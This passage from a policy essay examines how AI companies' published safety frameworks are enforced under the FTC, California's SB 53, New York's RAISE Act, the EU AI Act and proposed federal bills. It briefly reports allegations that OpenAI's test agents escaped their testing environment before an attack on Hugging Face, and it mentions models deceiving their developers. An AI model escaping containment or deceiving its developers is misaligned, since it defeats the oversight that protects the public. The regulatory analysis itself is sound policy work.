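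Ayres and Braithwaite also described "enforced self-regulation", in which each company writes its own safety rules and submits them to a government agency, which can reject rules that are too weak. Once the agency approves the rules, the company's own inspectors check that staff follow them, and the government can punish violations. Recent AI laws include much of this idea but mostly don't require the government to approve a company's rules.

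### Punishing false claims

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which protects consumers, can act against a deceptive claim even if no law required the company to make it. It has used this power since the late 1990s against companies that broke their own privacy policies. The FTC usually cannot fine a company for a first deception, but it can obtain an order and seek heavy penalties if the company breaks it. In 2011, it accused Facebook of breaking its privacy promises, and Facebook accepted an order. In 2019, Facebook agreed to pay $5 billion for violating that order.

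An FTC official confirmed to Reuters on 30 September 2026 that the agency was investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI companies. The inquiry does not appear to have led to a case yet.

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026 over the attack on Hugging Face. According to the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, OpenAI assured the public that it kept strict control over tests of experimental models and watched them constantly. The state alleges that in the weeks before the attack the company ignored or missed signs that its agents had already escaped the testing environment.

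California wants a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from the risky ones, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out for a problem every major AI company has identified. The company also said it has published detailed reports and strengthened its safeguards. The state still has to prove its allegations.

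CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* reports that the state is suing under its unfair competition law, which covers fraudulent business practices, and for public nuisance, which covers conduct that endangers the public. The deception claim depends on what OpenAI told people about its oversight. If OpenAI had said nothing, that claim would be much harder to make, but the state could still argue that the tests were a nuisance.

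A lawsuit can also produce information that voluntary evaluators cannot demand. The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) reports Bonta's complaint that OpenAI has not answered detailed questions about its cybersecurity incidents. If a company refuses METR or Apollo access, they can only report the refusal, whereas California can ask a judge to make OpenAI produce its records. But the state sued four months after the attack, so this kind of checking comes too late to stop a launch.

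### California's duty to follow a published policy

California's Senate Bill 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. It followed a stricter bill that Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024 (Goodwin, 2025). Its main duties apply to developers that have used more than 10²⁶ computing operations to train a model and had revenue above $500 million in the previous year.

California's *SB 53* (2025) requires these companies to write, publish and comply with a safety framework. The framework must cover ten subjects, including how the company identifies dangerous capabilities, reviews safeguards before release and protects its model weights. The law doesn't limit how dangerous a model may be or set a point at which a company must stop training it.

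Companies must also send summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use to the state's Office of Emergency Services, normally every three months. Nobody is required to inspect the company to check whether the summaries are accurate. A version of the bill that Stanford Law School (2025) analysed in August 2025 still had a section on independent audits, but the final law only requires companies to describe how they use third parties.

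Legislators weakened the bill in other ways too. According to a California Legislature analysis, amendments cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million per violation, made reports on internal risks confidential, exempted false statements that a company made reasonably and in good faith, and narrowed some categories of incident to those that cause actual harm.

The reporting requirement could exclude serious warnings. A company must report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days, but a loss of control counts only if it causes death or injury. No injuries have been reported from the attack on Hugging Face, so OpenAI would have had to report it only if it fitted another category, such as a model deceiving its developer in a way that materially increased the risk of catastrophe.

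The penalty is small for the companies it covers. Suppose a company could earn $40 million by skipping a promised safeguard and launching a month early. Even if the state were certain to discover the breach, a single $1 million fine would leave the company $39 million ahead, so the fine alone would not deter it. The state might count several violations, however, and customers might object to a public finding that the company broke its word.

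A company can also change its framework, but if the change is material, it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. The wording seems to let a company relax a safeguard and act on the new rule up to a month before telling the public. A court might still hold the company to the version that was public at the time.

One early dispute was over the wording of OpenAI's framework. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 when it released its GPT-5.3-Codex model. The group said the framework required safeguards against misaligned behaviour for any model at the High level in cybersecurity. OpenAI replied that these safeguards applied only to models that could also act independently for long periods. It acknowledged that the wording was ambiguous but said it was confident it had complied.

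Only the attorney general can sue for the penalty, and he does not appear to have collected one yet. The title page of his November complaint cites the unfair competition and nuisance laws instead of SB 53, although an unfair competition claim can rest on a breach of another law. His office has been preparing for more such work. Jenner & Block's *California Continues To Lead On AI With New Legislation And Enforcement Steps* (2025) reports that Attorney General Bonta planned to hire an AI expert and "investigative technologists".

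### What the law does for employees who speak up

Under SB 53, a company that fails to follow its published framework breaks the law. Some employees can therefore report a broken promise, such as a skipped test, to the attorney general. The company may not retaliate against them or use a contract to keep them quiet if they have reasonable cause to believe what they report.

The special protection covers employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. The legislature removed contractors from it before the bill passed. An engineer on another team who notices the skipped test would have to rely on California's general whistleblower law.

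If the company dismisses an employee who made a report and she sues, she must first show that the report probably contributed to the decision. The company must then prove, to a higher standard, that it would have dismissed her anyway. The judge can temporarily block retaliation while the case continues, and must consider whether the retaliation would discourage colleagues from using their own rights. In Granovetter's model of the hundred employees, that protection could preserve the person willing to speak first.

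Large companies must also offer an anonymous internal reporting channel, give monthly updates to anyone who reports a problem, and share the reports with officers and directors at least once a quarter. Those reports could help a board committee that otherwise hears only from executives, though they might still arrive after the model has launched.

SB 53 protects employees who disclose information to state and federal authorities, their managers, or colleagues with authority to investigate. It does not protect disclosures to journalists or outside evaluators such as METR. The law would therefore do little for an employee whose company objects to her contacts with an outside safety group. Two of the three researchers dismissed by OpenAI say this happened to them.

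### New York, Illinois and the European Union

New York's RAISE Act resembles California's law but gives more of the work to a specialised body, a new office for AI developers inside the Department of Financial Services, which already supervises banks and insurers. If it gets enough technical staff, that office could provide the continuing attention that Short and Toffel associate with companies keeping their promises. Illinois's frontier safety law requires the outside audits that California dropped.

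In the European Union, AI companies can decline to sign a code of practice, but they must still obey the law behind it. The AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce severe risks. The safety chapter of the code, published in July 2025, describes one way to do this. Signatories write a safety framework, give it to the European Commission's AI Office, report serious incidents and, in most cases, use outside evaluators. A company that doesn't sign must show by other means that it complies with the Act.

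The Commission gained its enforcement powers over these developers on 2 August 2026. It can request documents, evaluate a model itself, ask a company to reduce a serious risk or withdraw the model, and impose a fine. Of all these measures, the Commission's powers come closest to Ayres and Braithwaite's pyramid.

| Measure | What a company must do | Who checks | Maximum penalty | Start | Use by early December 2026 |
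|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Publish a safety framework, follow it and report serious incidents | The emergency office receives reports, and the attorney general can sue | $1 million per violation | 1 January 2026 | No known fine |
| New York's RAISE Act | Publish a safety framework and report incidents within 72 hours | A new state office, and the attorney general can sue | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | 1 January 2027 | Not yet in force |
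| EU AI Act, with its code of practice | Assess and reduce severe risks | The Commission's AI Office | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Duties from August 2025, Commission powers from August 2026 | No known fine |
| US law on deceptive claims | Make no misleading claims to consumers | The FTC | Usually an order first, then fines for breaking it | Long in force | Inquiry under way |

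For a company with annual revenue of $50 billion, the largest European fine would be $1.5 billion, while a Californian fine for one violation would be $1 million. The European fine is more likely to influence a decision about a launch, but the Commission would first have to use a four-month-old power against some of the world's richest companies.

### Federal bills after the midterms

No federal law yet requires AI companies to keep their safety frameworks. In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a draft bill that would require this. According to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026), large developers would have to hire licensed auditors every six months and give them full access to records, staff and systems. A company that broke the rules could pay up to $1 million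 per violation per day.

In return, states would lose, for at least three years, the power to regulate how companies build AI models. Congress had already rejected similar limits. Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026) reports that the Senate voted 99 to 1 in July 2025 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI laws from a larger bill, and that an attempt to add such a ban to the annual defence bill also failed.

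The sponsors then split the draft into separate bills and introduced the one on frontier safety, the FRONTIER Act, on 23 July. According to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026), the act would keep the published plans, incident reports and outside reviews, and Trahan's office said the package would turn the frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois into federal ones. Obernolte hoped for a committee hearing in November and a full House vote in December.

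The November elections changed the bargaining by giving Democrats majorities in both chambers from January 2027. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report that Trahan was rewriting the bill to override only state laws weaker than the federal one, so states could demand more than Congress did. The new version would also require disclosures and audits when companies use AI to build new models with little human involvement. Obernolte had not agreed to the changes.

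A Democratic majority does not guarantee a law, because President Trump has resisted slowing AI development and could veto one. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each chamber. With the 259 House seats and 56 Senate seats that Lau and colleagues count, Democrats would need about 31 Republican votes in the House and 11 in the Senate.

Even a bill that may not pass can affect what companies do. Some may restrain themselves to persuade Congress that a law is unnecessary, as in Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett's model. That model does not cover companies such as Anthropic and OpenAI, whose leaders have asked for tighter rules.

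### Would companies promise less?

The main objection to enforcing voluntary promises is that companies will stop making ambitious ones. Suppose California applied SB 53's approach to the ammonia warehouses in the first chapter. One company's policy is to close any warehouse with a failed valve, and another's is to "take appropriate steps". Both keep a warehouse open for nine weeks with a failed valve. The state could easily fine the company that made the clear promise, but it would struggle to prove that the other had broken its word. At the next annual review, the first company's lawyers would probably advise it to adopt the second company's vaguer wording.

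AI companies' frameworks do not yet show whether this is happening. Less than eight weeks after SB 53 took effect, Anthropic dropped its unconditional promise to pause. The timing fits the objection, but the company gave other reasons, mainly competition, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind had loosened their own commitments months before Newsom signed the law. Nobody seems to have compared the frameworks before and after the law in a way that could separate its effect from that of competition.

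Anthropic's conduct suggests another way for a company to limit its legal exposure. In December 2025 it published a Frontier Compliance Framework to meet SB 53, and described its Responsible Scaling Policy as a voluntary policy that might go beyond what the law required. If courts accept that division, a company could put its minimum duties in the legal document and its more ambitious promises in the voluntary one, where the state could not fine it just for failing to keep them. The company could still violate SB 53 by lying about either, because the law also forbids materially false statements about how a company manages catastrophic risk.

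The European code provides a little more evidence that a promise with legal force can still attract companies if refusing it makes it harder for them to show that they are obeying the law. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI signed the whole code, although they knew that the Commission would soon be able to fine them. Signing gave them a clearer way to show that they were complying with the Act. Meta refused to sign in 2025, citing legal uncertainty and requirements that it said went beyond the Act, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security.

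Privacy policies have had legal force for longer. California has required commercial websites to publish one and follow it since 2004. *Privacy Policies over Time* (Amos, Acar and colleagues, 2021) analysed about a million policies and found that their typical length had doubled over two decades and that they had become harder to read. These findings show that a duty to publish can produce documents that few customers could use to hold a company to account. Longer policies do not necessarily promise less, however, since new laws also required companies to disclose more.

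Supporters of enforcement can reply that a vague promise was never worth much. If a company would delete its pledge to close a dangerous warehouse as soon as someone could enforce it, the company might not have kept that pledge when a valve broke. A modest promise that a company keeps can protect people better than an ambitious one it abandons. This reply is less convincing for companies that sincerely set difficult goals but cannot be sure of meeting them, because they might do more good by publishing those goals than by promising only what they know they can achieve.

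Lawmakers could reduce the problem by letting a company label some statements as goals while setting a minimum for its binding commitments. SB 53 lists the subjects a company's framework must cover but sets no minimum level of safety. Under Ayres and Braithwaite's enforced self-regulation, an agency would send back a promise to "take appropriate steps" and ask the company which steps it would take, and how soon. That agency would need staff who understand AI models well enough to recognise a weak framework, and California has given nobody the job of approving frameworks.
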